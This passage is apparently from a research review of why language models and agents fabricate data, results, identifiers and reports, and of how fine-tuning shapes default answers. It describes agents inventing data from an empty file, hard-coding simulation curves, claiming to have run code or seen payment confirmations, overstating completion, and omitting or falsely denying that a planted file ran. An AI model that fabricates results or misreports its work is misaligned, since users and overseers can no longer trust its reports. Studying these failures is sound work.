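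Some of the tasks do have an honest answer. For example, one asks whether to launch a recommendation system that improves some measures and worsens others, and an agent can answer by discussing both. No model had trouble with this kind of task.

Seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each attempted every task once, for 231 runs in total. Yang and colleagues judged 36 runs (15.6%) to be failures, meaning explicit misconduct. Kimi 2.5 Pro accounted for 12 of these and Claude for one. In another 43 runs, the agent did poor work without committing misconduct, so the overall problem rate of 34.2% is not a fabrication rate. The researchers labelled the runs themselves and did not measure how often they agreed.

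### The empty sensor file

In one task, the file of sensor readings from rotating machinery had nine column headings but no rows. Claude still reported loading 2,400 rows and wrote a full maintenance report about them. The table shows what the task supplied and what Claude added.

| Part of the report | Supplied by the task | Added by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Methods, results, discussion and figures, ending in prioritised recommendations | A maintenance schedule in tiers |
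| Scenario | Several rotating machines with vibration and temperature sensors | Four machines, with names running from PUMP-01 to COMP-01 |
| Values | Column names and units | 2,400 rows, vibration of 3.50 mm/s, a bearing temperature of 62.3 °C and 1,487 revolutions per minute |
| Authority | None | Thresholds from the standard ISO 10816-3 |

The frame and the outline of the scenario came mostly from the instructions, so a similar layout in other models' reports would be weak evidence about the models. The values are more interesting because nothing in the file suggested them. They are also realistic. A common type of electric motor runs just below 1,500 revolutions per minute on a 50 Hz supply, and ISO 10816-3 is a real standard for judging machine vibration. Claude seems to have filled the slots with typical values from industrial practice, though this is an inference from a single report.

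It is unknown whether these values are defaults. Six of the seven models invented data every time Yang and colleagues repeated this task under the original instructions, but the researchers did not compare what the models invented. Another model might also have made up a PUMP-01, or a set of wind turbines instead.

The statistics in the report agreed with one another, probably because Claude had written a program to generate the readings and then analysed its output. The program's name and structure made it look like an ordinary data-preparation step. A reader would have to open the original file to find that it was empty.

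In the laboratory task, invented values could cause an accident. The notes described how to make copper nanoparticles but marked some steps as "not fully written here". Kimi filled the gaps with a centrifuge speed of 4,000 revolutions per minute and ethanol to stop the reaction. It attributed these details to a "literature correlation", which made them look researched.

### Removing the pressure to finish

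The agents' instructions made honesty difficult. They forbade stopping because of "errors, missing data, or uncertainty" and forbade asking questions. The agents had a command for quitting, but its description equated quitting with project failure.

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of this pressure by running each of the three missing-data tasks three times per model, with and without these instructions.

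| | With pressure | Without pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with invented data | 36 of 63 (57.1%) | 35 of 63 (55.6%) |
| Runs with undisclosed invented data | 13 of 63 (20.6%) | 2 of 63 (3.2%) |

The agents invented data about equally often with and without the pressure. In the runs where they invented data, they failed to disclose it 36% of the time with the pressure and 6% of the time without it.

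Yang and colleagues conclude that models have an internal preference for completing tasks, whatever the prompt. The experiment does not fully support this, because the remaining instructions apparently still required a comprehensive report with mandatory figures, which an agent cannot produce from an empty file without inventing something. A fairer test would also remove this requirement, or tell the agent that a short note about missing data is acceptable.

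According to the paper's abstract, all seven models generated synthetic data when data were missing. The repeat runs contradict this, because GPT-5.2 did not do so in any of its 18 runs. It failed one of the missing-data tasks in the main test, but its repeat runs show that a model can receive these instructions and still not make up a dataset.

Fabrication also depended on the task. Under pressure, all 36 cases came from the empty sensor file and an oceanographic file that lacked most of the measurements the task needed. No model added synthetic data to the file that contained a week of real electricity readings. The totals with and without pressure were nearly identical, but Gemini's behaviour changed. Without pressure, it invented sensor data in one run instead of three, but invented electricity data in two runs instead of none.

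Under pressure, each model made the same choice about whether to invent data in all three runs of a task. For the sensor file, however, every model was inconsistent between runs in disclosing that it had invented data. Some repetition was expected because the temperature was zero, but the runs were not identical.

### When a simulation fails

Agents also fabricate data after a real attempt at the work. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to reproduce the numerical results of 30 published physics papers by writing the code from scratch. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 92% for following instructions and 78% for understanding the methods, but only 21% for the accuracy of its data. No agent fully reproduced any of the papers.

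In several tasks, fabrication followed the same three steps:

1. The agent wrote plausible simulation code, but the code crashed, failed to converge or ran too slowly.
2. Instead of looking for the cause, the agent generated numbers from a simplified formula, fixed values or a hand-fitted curve.
3. It saved these numbers in the required files and format, so the result looked complete.

One task involved the density matrix renormalisation group, a method for calculating the properties of chains of interacting quantum particles. The method starts with a rough solution and improves it by sweeping back and forth along the chain. The agent wrote code for all the stages, but its "sweep" only repeated the start-up stage. Instead of using the simulation, the scripts for the figures drew exponential decay curves with decay constants written directly into the code. Several figures were wrong by orders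 of magnitude.

The recurring sequence of events resembles a stock scenario, although it describes what the agents did, not what they claimed. The exponential curve may be a default choice, since many quantities in physics decay exponentially. Qiu and colleagues ran every task three times with each agent, but they do not report whether the same curves or constants recurred, or how many tasks had fabricated data.

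The instructions prohibited hard-coded results. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents gradually stop following such rules over a long task, as they write code, debug it and produce output. This is plausible, but an agent could also break a rule because it has run out of other ways to produce the file. Repeating the prohibition just before the agent saves its results would help distinguish these explanations.

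The agents also relied on common conventions where a paper used different ones. In a task about quarks, the paper used k for the string tension, a measure of the force that holds quarks together. The agent had switched to a more modern formulation with a parameter called κ (kappa), and it misread the paper's k as κ. This was a mistake rather than an invented result, but it arose in a similar way, when the agent made a familiar choice instead of the one the source required.

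### Invented names for machines and parts

Sometimes an agent has to supply a value before it can do any work, such as a machine's code to look up a factory's records. Chethan (2026), in *Template-as-Ontology*, tested what Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, would supply if nobody had told it the codes. The model had to turn questions into database queries, with 12 questions about each of five simulated factories and a warehouse.

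In 31 of the 72 queries, the model invented an identifier. Chethan sorted these into three types.

| Type of invention | Number | Examples | Correct codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable name for the right machine | 18 | CNC-Bay-1, Bonding-Station | S1, S4 |
| Generic factory name | 9 | Line-1, Station-A, Cell-3 | – |
| Near-copy of a specialised code | 4 | BOND-VOID-002, SUP-TORAY-02 | BND-VOID-001, SUP-CF-TORAY-01 |

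Many of the invented identifiers consist of one or two descriptive words followed by a hyphen and a number or letter, as does Claude's PUMP-01. Real factories also name machines this way, so the shared format is weak evidence of a template. "Line-1" looks like a default that could fit almost any plant, but Chethan does not report how often each name occurred.

The near-copies are hard to explain as pure guesses, because the model came within a letter and a digit of BND-VOID-001 while supposedly having no information about the codes. Chethan ran the six sets of questions in one session without clearing the conversation, and acknowledges that some identifiers leaked from one set to the next. The model may therefore have seen similar codes in earlier results and imitated them.

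The 43% rate is also uncertain. Another 27 queries returned no records. The study's totals count these separately from the inventions, but its text attributes all 27 to invented identifiers. If the text is correct, the model invented an identifier in 58 of the 72 queries, or 81%. The study ran each query only once, with a single model, at a temperature of zero.

The number of invented codes necessarily fell to zero when the software gave the model a list of valid codes and blocked all others.

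### Values that a tool never returned

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for exact values from fictional databases, such as a bank balance or a patient's haemoglobin level. The model had to call a tool, which always failed. In the main analysis, the researchers classed 14.1% of 688 replies as dishonest because the model either presented an invented value without a warning or declined for a made-up reason, such as a policy that did not exist.

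The form of the failure made an enormous difference. When the tool reported an error or a timeout, none of the replies were dishonest. When it reported success but returned something unusable, the rate depended on what it returned:

- 45.3% when a redaction label replaced the value
- 23.3% when the value was corrupted
- 8.1% when the result was empty

These percentages overstate how often the model made up a value. Sethi and colleagues also counted a reply as a fabrication if it repeated the corrupted text as the answer, such as a balance of "#Zx!!", which a reader would soon notice was wrong. The model could repeat redacted or corrupted values but had little to repeat when the result was empty, which may partly explain the lower rate for empty results.

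Adding one sentence that required the model to state whether retrieval had succeeded or failed before answering reduced the rate of dishonest replies from 14.1% to 0.87%. The model could therefore usually recognise when retrieval had failed, but without the added sentence it often went straight to an answer.

The empty sensor file resembles the failures Gemini handled badly. It opened normally and had the right headings, so no error message interrupted the work.

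### Claims about actions

Models also invent actions. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation, it claimed to have used a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. In another, it gave a user a number that it wrongly called prime, then blamed a copying error.

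A programmer answering a question online might truthfully mention a laptop or a copying mistake. The o3 claims follow the same pattern, each filling in a machine and a procedure. This suggests that the model had learned how people explain their results, but Transluce did not trace the claims to specific training texts.

Newer tests examine agents that can run code and use websites, and these agents often mix false claims with true ones. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 235 of the unfaithful claims it analysed (69.3%) overstated the success of the work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the code and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the code to the wrong place and never delivered the requested change. Another updated one form and reported that all changes were in place, although other controls on the same page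 still lacked the requested menu.

These agents had done much of the work and may have taken a successful test as proof that the whole task was complete. "Done" is a stock phrase, but agents should also say it when they have finished a task, so its recurrence isn't proof of anything.

An agent can also invent an observation and then act on it. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked a "Pay" button and claimed to see a payment confirmation that had never appeared. It then created real calendar entries from reservation details it had not seen either. A payment page normally leads to a confirmation, so the model supplied the usual next event. Anyone who later looked at the calendar would find apparent evidence that the booking existed.

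Such claims are common enough that developers track them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Anthropic measures false claims of completion in its Claude 5 models and that OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the problems of GPT-5.6. It also cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour were inaccurate self-reports.

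### How a model explains its own arithmetic

A model can also give a false account of how it reached a correct answer. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers examined the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found several paths working in parallel. One estimated the sum, another worked out its last digit from the 6 and the 9, and together they gave 95.

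When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The arithmetic is correct and the method would give the right answer. The only fabricated part is the claim that Claude had used this method.

According to Anthropic, Claude learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but it learned to add through training that adjusted its internal computation directly. Its explanation therefore need not match how it adds. The method taught in school serves as a template that Claude fills in with the digits of the problem. We would expect Claude to give the same explanation for similar sums, though the published example covers only one.

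The researchers found a less innocent case when they asked Claude for the cosine of a large number. Claude claimed to have calculated it, but they found no trace of a calculation. When they included a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards and produced steps that led to that answer. The method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so Claude may have done a calculation that the researchers missed. The evidence is stronger in the addition example, where they could see what the model did instead.

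### Gap-filling or concealment?

False reports about work have two main explanations. A model may fill the gaps in a familiar kind of report, as it fills the slots in a reference, or it may have learned to hide failures that it has in some sense recognised.

The arithmetic example is strong evidence for gap-filling. Claude's answer was right, so there was no mistake to hide, and Claude probably had no access to the process it was describing. Something similar may have happened with o3. Transluce pointed out that OpenAI's reasoning models do not retain their earlier reasoning in later turns of a conversation. When a user asks how such a model obtained a number, the record may be gone, and the model can then only admit ignorance or make up a plausible story.

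The tool failures also fit this explanation. Gemini accurately reported error messages, which a model that had learned to hide failures should have hidden too. It went wrong mainly when the tool call was marked successful but returned something other than a usable value where the answer should have been.

Elaborate false evidence does not necessarily point to concealment either. When Qwen 3.5 had no key for the commercial model it was supposed to use, it made up the service's reply, including a message number and usage statistics. Yang and colleagues call this a false audit trail, but real replies from the service contain the same fields, so a model that was only imitating the format would include them too. The invented debugger session in the curl report could have arisen the same way. Qwen's claim that the analysis had used the real service is harder to excuse, because Qwen had just written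 the substitute itself.

The best evidence for concealment comes from cases where a model mentions a problem while working but omits it from its report. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents on projects containing a planted file with the same name as a legitimate code module, so that programs loaded it by mistake. Agents triggered the planted code in 62 trials. They expressed awareness of a risk at some point in 46 of these, but only 13 of the final reports mentioned the security issue. One agent, using GLM-5.3, claimed that the file had never run, although the logs recorded 19 executions.

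A short report omits most of what happened, so an omission is not always an attempt to hide something. The false denial is more serious, but the planted file could run without any visible sign, and the agent may have guessed that it had not run. These results show that agents do not reliably report what they were aware of during the work, but they do not establish the reason.

Halstead and Westover present more direct evidence. They gave OpenAI's o3-mini tasks it could not carry out, such as working through a piece of code exactly as written and giving the result. The model sometimes claimed to have completed them, and they report that its written reasoning often showed an intention to deceive. They suggest this could be a predictable result of how OpenAI trained the model, but also propose other explanations and experiments to test them.

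The weight this evidence deserves depends on whether the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Claude's account of its addition shows that such text can't always be taken at face value. However, Claude gave that account afterwards, while o3-mini wrote its reasoning before answering and could draw on it in the answer. A plan to mislead written before a misleading answer is therefore better evidence of what produced that answer than a later explanation, though still not proof.

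The prompt test in *SciIntegrity-Bench* suggests that both explanations may be partly right, at different stages. Pressure to finish barely changed how often agents invented data, which fits gap-filling, but it greatly increased how often they failed to disclose the invention. An agent told never to stop because of missing data might omit the disclosure because it conflicts with that instruction, so the result does not show that training taught agents to conceal the substitution.

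Training clearly has some influence. OpenAI, for example, reduced deceptive answers about missing charts by rewarding models for admitting that a task was impossible. Such a reward could teach a model to notice gaps, or it could make the model more willing to report gaps it had already noticed. Researchers could test which by asking an agent, before it writes its report, whether the data file contained any rows. If the agent correctly says there were none and then describes 2,400 readings, it has not merely overlooked the gap.

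## Does training on a technical field add templates?

When Li and Liu fine-tuned a model on financial text, it fabricated far more, and the same sums of money kept appearing in its summaries. Companies often fine-tune a general model on financial, medical or legal text so that it uses the field's terms and formats, and they might also expect it to fabricate less in that field.

### One model before and after financial training

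The researchers began with an instruction-following version of Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, and made two new versions. They trained the finance-text model on about 1,000 synthetic examples of writing summaries and listing key points and risks, which they had built from public financial texts. They trained the mixed model on examples of this kind plus about 500 questions and answers on financial concepts and 2,000 calculations, such as ratios and growth rates.

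All three models summarised the same 240 inputs at a temperature of zero. Of these, 160 were synthetic and 80 came from 10-K filings, the annual reports that companies file with US regulators. Half of the inputs contained absolute figures, such as revenue in dollars. The other half contained percentages or no figures at all, so a model had to invent any sum of money it included.

One excerpt stated that Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose 142% in fiscal year 2025 but gave no amounts. The original model repeated the 142%. The table shows what the other two models wrote.

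| Slot | Source | Finance-text model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Not given | USD 1.3 billion | USD 1.3 billion |
| Growth | 142% (data centres) | 13% | 11% overall, 14% for data centres |
| Operating cash flow | Not given | USD 1038 million | USD 1011 million |
| Other claims | – | Operating income fell because of higher costs | Net debt was stable |

Both summaries used almost the same frame, with slots for revenue, growth and operating cash flow. The models had no information about revenue or cash flow, but the source did give the data-centre growth rate, which the mixed model replaced with 14%. Template injection can therefore replace facts in the input with defaults, as well as fill gaps.

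The same phrases appeared in many of the fine-tuned models' other summaries, but in none of the original model's. The next table gives the percentage of each fine-tuned model's 240 summaries that contained them.

| Phrase | Finance-text model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|
| "operating cash flow of USD" | 97 | 80 |
| "USD 1011 million" | 0 | 50 |
| "USD 3.3 billion" | 37 | 2 |
| "USD 1033 million" | 28 | 0 |
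| "USD 138 million" | 18 | 27 |
| "USD 1.3 billion" | 14 | 24 |
| "growth of 11%" | 9 | 20 |
| "maintained stable net debt" | 1 | 7 |

The cash-flow phrase is part of the frame and could also appear in a correct summary. The sums of money are recurring exact values, and the claim about stable debt is closer to a stock scenario.

Two thirds of the inputs were synthetic, and many of those closely resembled the training examples, although Li and Liu describe the inputs as unrelated. Both fine-tuned models used at least one of the 14 phrases on the researchers' list in every summary of a synthetic input. The templates also carried over to real filings, where at least one phrase appeared in 95% of the finance-text model's summaries and 59% of the mixed model's.

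The training did improve some skills. On a five-point automatic score, the finance-text model rose from 3.8 to 4.9 for listing key points and from 3.6 to 4.4 for listing risks, but fell from 4.7 to 1.6 for summaries. Li and Liu suggest the model had stopped condensing the source and instead wrote what a financial summary usually contains.

### How many of the sums did the models invent?

Li and Liu used an automatic rule to flag summaries containing sums of money that did not come from the input. It flagged 5.4% of the original model's summaries, 82.5% of the finance-text model's and 90.8% of the mixed model's.

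The rule also flags some correctly copied figures. In the detailed results, it flagged 15 of the original model's summaries (15 out of 240 is 6.3%, not 5.4%), 14 of which summarized real filings that contained figures. Li and Liu inspected such cases by hand and found that the model had copied the figures faithfully. When people checked the rule on 50 inputs, six of its seven false alarms again involved the original model. Correcting these false alarms would therefore widen the gap between the original and the fine-tuned models.

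Inputs without absolute figures mostly avoid this problem because they contain no sums to copy. For these inputs, the rule flagged 0.8% of the original model's summaries, 96.7% of the finance-text model's, and 90.0% of the mixed model's. This is the study's strongest evidence that fine-tuning increased fabrication.

The reported link between templates and fabrication is weaker. Among the finance-text model's summaries with a listed phrase, 84.3% contained a flagged sum, compared with none of the four summaries without one. But nine of the 14 listed phrases are sums of money or lead directly into one. An unsupported "USD 3.3 billion" therefore counts as both a template and a fabrication, so the correlation partly results from how the two are counted. The mixed model also had flagged sums in 16 of its 33 summaries without a listed phrase, so the list does not cover everything that model invented.

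Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The abstract gives the mixed model's fabrication rate as 98%, while the tables give 90.8%. The recommendations put "USD 1011 million" at 58% and "USD 3.3 billion" at 43%, but the recurrence table puts them at 50% and 37%. An appendix mentions earlier results from a smaller set of synthetic inputs, so the higher figures may be left over from a previous version. Both sets of figures show a large effect.

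### Did arithmetic training make it worse?

Li and Liu conclude that the arithmetic data increased fabrication. Because they had trained the mixed model on 3.5 times as many examples as the finance-text model, they also trained a control model on 3,500 examples of financial text alone. The rule flagged 64.6% of the control model's summaries. They calculate that adding more financial text lowered the rate by 17.9 percentage points, and that the different content of the mixed data raised it by 26.2 points.

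On all 27 synthetic inputs in a manual inspection, the control repeated one sentence until it ran out of space. The sentence was usually correct, and the repetition left no room for invented figures. This affects both the fall of 17.9 points and the rise of 26.2, because Li and Liu calculated both from the control's 64.6%. They accept that the fall is unreliable but maintain that the rise is unaffected. If the control had fabricated as often as the finance-text model, the rise would have been only about eight points.

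The mixed model had a higher fabrication rate than the finance-text model only on inputs that contained absolute figures (91.7% versus 69.2%). On inputs without them, its rate was lower (90.0% versus 96.7%). The extra training data may have made the model worse at using figures in the input without making it more likely to invent missing ones. The study can't separate the effect of the calculations from that of the financial questions and answers, because the mixed model trained on both.

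Poor arithmetic is an unlikely cause of the inventions. The original model got none of 50 financial calculations within 1% of the correct answer, yet it rarely invented a sum in a summary. A version trained only on calculations reached that accuracy on 32% of the 50.

### Medical and legal models

The financial study used one small model and one field. Jung and Gonen compared three specialised models with general ones, using about 1,000 invented terms for each field. The figures are average fabrication rates for questions about a term's existence, meaning, date and place.

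| Field | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B: 90.1% | MedGemma 4B: 47.2% |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B: 66.8% | BioMistral 7B: 76.0% |
| Law | Mistral 7B: 63.8% | SaulLM 7B: 89.7% |

Specialisation can thus accompany either more or less fabrication. MedGemma had more room to improve, since Gemma 3 4B fabricated on nine in ten questions, but Jung and Gonen did not investigate which part of MedGemma's training made the difference. Despite its lower fabrication rate, MedGemma still defaulted to basal cell carcinoma when shown masked skin lesions in a separate test.

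Like the benchmark's other results, these rates do not show whether the inventions recur, so they cannot show whether the training added templates.

### How fine-tuning sets a default answer

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) deliberately changed a model's default answer. They reasoned that during training, a model can use what it learned in pretraining to answer familiar questions but not unfamiliar ones. For those, it can still reduce its training error by learning which answers are common among the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues call the result an intelligent "blind guess", and they expected the model to fall back on it whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

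In ordinary fine-tuning, the error on an example is −ln P(y), where P(y) is the probability the model gives to the correct answer y. Suppose all unfamiliar questions have four options, and the answer is B for half of them and C for the other half. A model that spreads its probability evenly over A, B, C and D has an average error of −ln 0.25 = 1.39. If it puts half on B and half on C, the error falls to −ln 0.5 = 0.69. Training therefore shifts probability to B and C, even if the model learns nothing about the questions.

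Kang and colleagues ran this experiment with Llama 2 7B and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. One copy trained on questions whose answers were spread evenly over the four letters. A second copy trained on questions where the answer to every unfamiliar one was B or C. On familiar new questions, both copies favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy's predictions approached an even spread, while the second's approached half B and half C.

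The same method can teach a model to abstain. When the unfamiliar questions in a trivia training set were answered "I don't know", the model gave that reply more often as new questions became less familiar. This pattern disappeared when the training set had just as many "I don't know" answers but did not reserve them for unfamiliar questions.

Rewards had a similar effect. In one multiple-choice experiment, the model gained 2 points for a correct answer and lost 3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options averaged −1.75 points. The model learned to guess when it also lost 3 points for abstaining, and to abstain when there was no penalty for doing so.

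These experiments show directly that fine-tuning data can set a default, because the researchers changed only how they labelled or rewarded the answers. But the defaults, a letter or "I don't know", were much simpler than a whole financial summary.

Other studies found similar effects with factual content. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) reports that fine-tuning on little-known facts lowered factual accuracy by 5–10%. It also proves that, in a theoretical model, such training can cause the model to ignore a question's subject and give a generic plausible answer, even when the model has stored the right one. An earlier paper with nearly the same title, *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* (2023), found that fine-tuned models too often answered other questions with rare names from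 their training set.

Training on a single text can be enough to make a model use a particular word in new contexts. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time, each containing one of 12 keywords. After learning a text that associated joy with the colour vermilion, a model also began to describe sand, skin and polluted water as vermilion. They measured the effect by dividing the keyword's probability after training by its probability before, and averaging this ratio over prompts on the same theme. They could detect it after the model had seen a text only three times. The effect was strongest for keywords to which the model had assigned a probability below about one in 1,000 in that text. It was much weaker for prompts on other themes.

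The origin of the filling is certain here because the researchers inserted it. But a large ratio does not necessarily mean that the model gives the answer often. If a word's probability rises from one in a million to one in 10,000, the ratio is 100, but the word will still hardly ever appear.

### What new facts do to old ones

A technical dataset usually contains facts that the model does not yet know. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model learns such facts. To identify what Google's PaLM 2-S knew, they collected 170 of its answers to each question and classed a fact as unknown if none was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on equally sized datasets with different proportions of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

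The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped at the best point, usually after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts did little harm because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on the test questions was lower. The researchers summarised the relationship as

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

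where K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a fraction of the whole training set. If half of the set is unknown, learning all of that half costs 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. The measured accuracy for such a set fell by the same amount, from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

Training also damaged the model's recall of facts it had known well. After 50 passes through a set of only unknown facts, it correctly answered 55.8% of the questions it had previously always got right, compared with 95.6% when training stopped at the best point. Relabelling the unknown examples as "I don't know" prevented the decline in accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer.

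Gekhman and colleagues thought the model had probably learned to give answers without knowledge to support them. A follow-up by Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, points to a different cause. They first reproduced the effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, where learning new facts lowered accuracy on old ones by about 15 points. They then taught a model which countries many invented places were in. Some places had names that resembled real cities, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes for names. With a million new places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points if the new names resembled cities, but by no more than four if they were codes.

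A model that had simply learned to answer without knowledge should have got worse in both cases. Kaplan and colleagues instead attribute the loss to interference. The model represents Bergadena and Milan in similar ways, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece. When they penalized the model for drifting from an earlier version's outputs, the loss fell from about 15 points to two, and the model still learned the new facts.

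This does not contradict Kang and colleagues, who studied questions that the model could not answer. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports that later work also found more fabrication after training on unknown facts, in longer answers and in instruction data. But most of these experiments used factual questions without supporting documents, as *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) notes. A financial summary is a different task because the model is given the source.

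### Did the financial models memorise their figures?

Li and Liu describe the recurring sums as memorised values, but they do not report searching their training examples for them. They leave the origin of the templates to future work. The original model never produced the sums, which shows that fine-tuning introduced them, but not that "USD 1011 million" appeared in the training data.

Some of the evidence fits poorly with simple memorisation. If the finance-text model had picked up "USD 3.3 billion" from its 1,000 examples, one would expect the figure to recur in the mixed model, which trained on the same kind of text. It appeared in only 2% of that model's summaries. Li and Liu also trained for a single pass and adjusted only the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. When Kaplan and colleagues restricted training to these layers, their model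 learned just 1% of the new facts. A sum that appeared in only a few training examples might therefore have little effect on the model, though one that appeared in hundreds could still become a default.

The models could also have produced the sums without copying them. A model that writes numbers digit by digit, and has learned only which digits are common in financial amounts, could produce the same amount every time at a temperature of zero, even if no training example contained it. Repeating the test at an ordinary temperature would show whether "USD 1011 million" is much more likely than other sums or only slightly more likely than many of them.

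Li and Liu have published the scripts that generated their synthetic data, so a text search could show whether the recurring sums are there. Comparing the training summaries with their source texts could also show whether the summaries contain figures that the sources lack. If they do, the work of Kang and colleagues suggests that the models learned to guess such figures from these examples.

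## Why does a model fill the gap, and why with the same content?

When a model writes "USD 1011 million" in half of its summaries, we need to explain both why it gave a sum of money instead of leaving one out and why it kept giving the same sum. Most research addresses only one of these questions.

### What usually fills the slot

Suppose a model has to name the journal that published a paper it has no information about. In its training text, 40% of papers on the subject appeared in journal A, 30% in B, 20% in C and 10% in D. Pretraining, like fine-tuning, penalises the model by −ln P(y), where P(y) is the probability it gave to the correct journal. If the model matches the four percentages, its average penalty is 1.28. If it puts 97% on A and 1% on each of the others, its average penalty is 2.78, because 60% of the time it gave the correct journal only 1%. No distribution does better than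 the true percentages unless the model has information about the particular paper. Pretraining therefore makes A the most likely answer, but the model will also sometimes name B, C or D.

A low temperature reduces this variation. At 0.5, the software squares each probability, which gives 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01. Dividing each by their total, 0.30, gives about 53%, 30%, 13% and 3%. The chance that two runs name the same journal rises from 30% to 39%.

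That is still far from the strongest defaults. For A to appear in 94 of 100 runs, as melanoma did in Claude's replies about a 65-year-old white man, the temperature would have to be about 0.1. At an ordinary temperature, a filling that recurs this often must have had most of the probability to begin with, so a mild preference in the training text is not enough. (The example also treats each name as one token. Most names take several, and the software applies the temperature to each.)

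The prompt does some of the narrowing. Many journals publish papers on education, but fewer would publish one on education governance and datafication.

### General patterns before individual facts

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied how small models learn what usually fills a slot in a sentence. They trained the models on biographies of made-up people, each with a unique name and six attributes, such as birthplace, university and employer. Every sentence gave the name and the type of attribute before the value, as in "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai". The researchers tested the models on new wordings, so a model could not succeed by reciting a sentence it had seen.

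The model first learned how common each attribute value was in the whole population. Its error then plateaued at the level expected from these frequencies alone. The model began to connect names with their attributes only after this plateau, whose length was almost proportional to the number of people in the data.

In the first phase, the model predicted values mainly from the words that indicate the type of attribute and made little use of the name. This is the simplest form of fabrication template, because "is a native of" determines the likely answers whoever the person is. During the plateau, the model's attention layers gradually learned to pass on information from the name. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had already finished the plateau phase, the plateau disappeared.

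As soon as the models began to learn individual facts, they also began to make overconfident wrong predictions about people who were not in the training data, instead of falling back on the population's frequencies. They were less confident about these people than about those they had seen, but more confident than those frequencies would justify.

This suggests two kinds of repetition. A general default appears regardless of the name in the prompt, as "USD 1011 million" did in summaries of different companies. A model may also have a strong wrong answer for one name, which reappears whenever someone repeats the question but not when they ask about someone else. The interference that Kaplan and colleagues found between Bergadena and Milan could produce the second kind. Zucchet and colleagues did not examine which wrong values their models produced, so this is an inference.

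Their standard model had 44 million parameters, and in the main experiments every person appeared equally often. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others. The researchers only speculate that models go through similar phases when they learn from ordinary text.

### How common facts displace rare ones

A model can also give a common answer even when it has learned the correct, rarer one. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that named Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. "North Korea" had more influence on the answer than "singer".

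To measure this effect, they trained models from scratch on artificial sequences whose frequencies they controlled. The sequences came in pairs that shared most of their tokens but had different endings, much as "Happy New" leads to "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" leads to "Day". One member of each pair was more common, by a ratio P that ranged from 2:1 to 100:1. The researchers measured how often the model gave the common ending to the rare beginning, and divided this by how often it completed the common sequence correctly. The resulting rate R followed the formula

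R = α log(P/P₀),

where α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of P therefore adds the same amount to R, whether the ratio goes from 5:1 to 10:1 or from 50:1 to 100:1.

R rose in the same way with model size and with the relative length of the shared text. Only one of the seven words in "A famous singer in North Korea is" indicates a singer, so the relative length is 7. A longer prompt around the same word would make the error more likely.

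Zhang and colleagues used these formulas to predict the error rates of models with up to 13 billion parameters after fine-tuning on made-up facts. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the observed rate. If the observed rate was 50%, a typical prediction would have been 46% or 54%.

This is impressive for such a simple formula, but the line can't continue indefinitely, because an error rate has a maximum. The artificial training data were very small (the paper gives the size as both 19.6 million and 1.96 million tokens). In ordinary text, nobody can count every way of stating a fact, so the formula can't yet predict which facts a frontier model will get wrong.

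For large models, the paper gives only individual examples. GPT-4o correctly gave a dead cat in Schrödinger's box a 0% chance of being alive. When a longer description of the box surrounded the word "dead", GPT-4o answered 50%, as in the famous version of the thought experiment. DeepSeek-V3 attributed a paper on scaling laws and model architectures to Kaplan, who wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws. Many errors like this would produce the pattern that Zhao and colleagues found in invented references, which disproportionately cite prominent researchers.

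The researchers also tried to recover the rarer answers. They compared the probabilities of the model's answers to the full prompt with those for a version that hid the neglected word, then favoured answers that the word made more likely. On their own test set, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 21.6% to 49.5%. The model must therefore have stored many correct answers that it did not normally give.

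### Which words trigger an invention?

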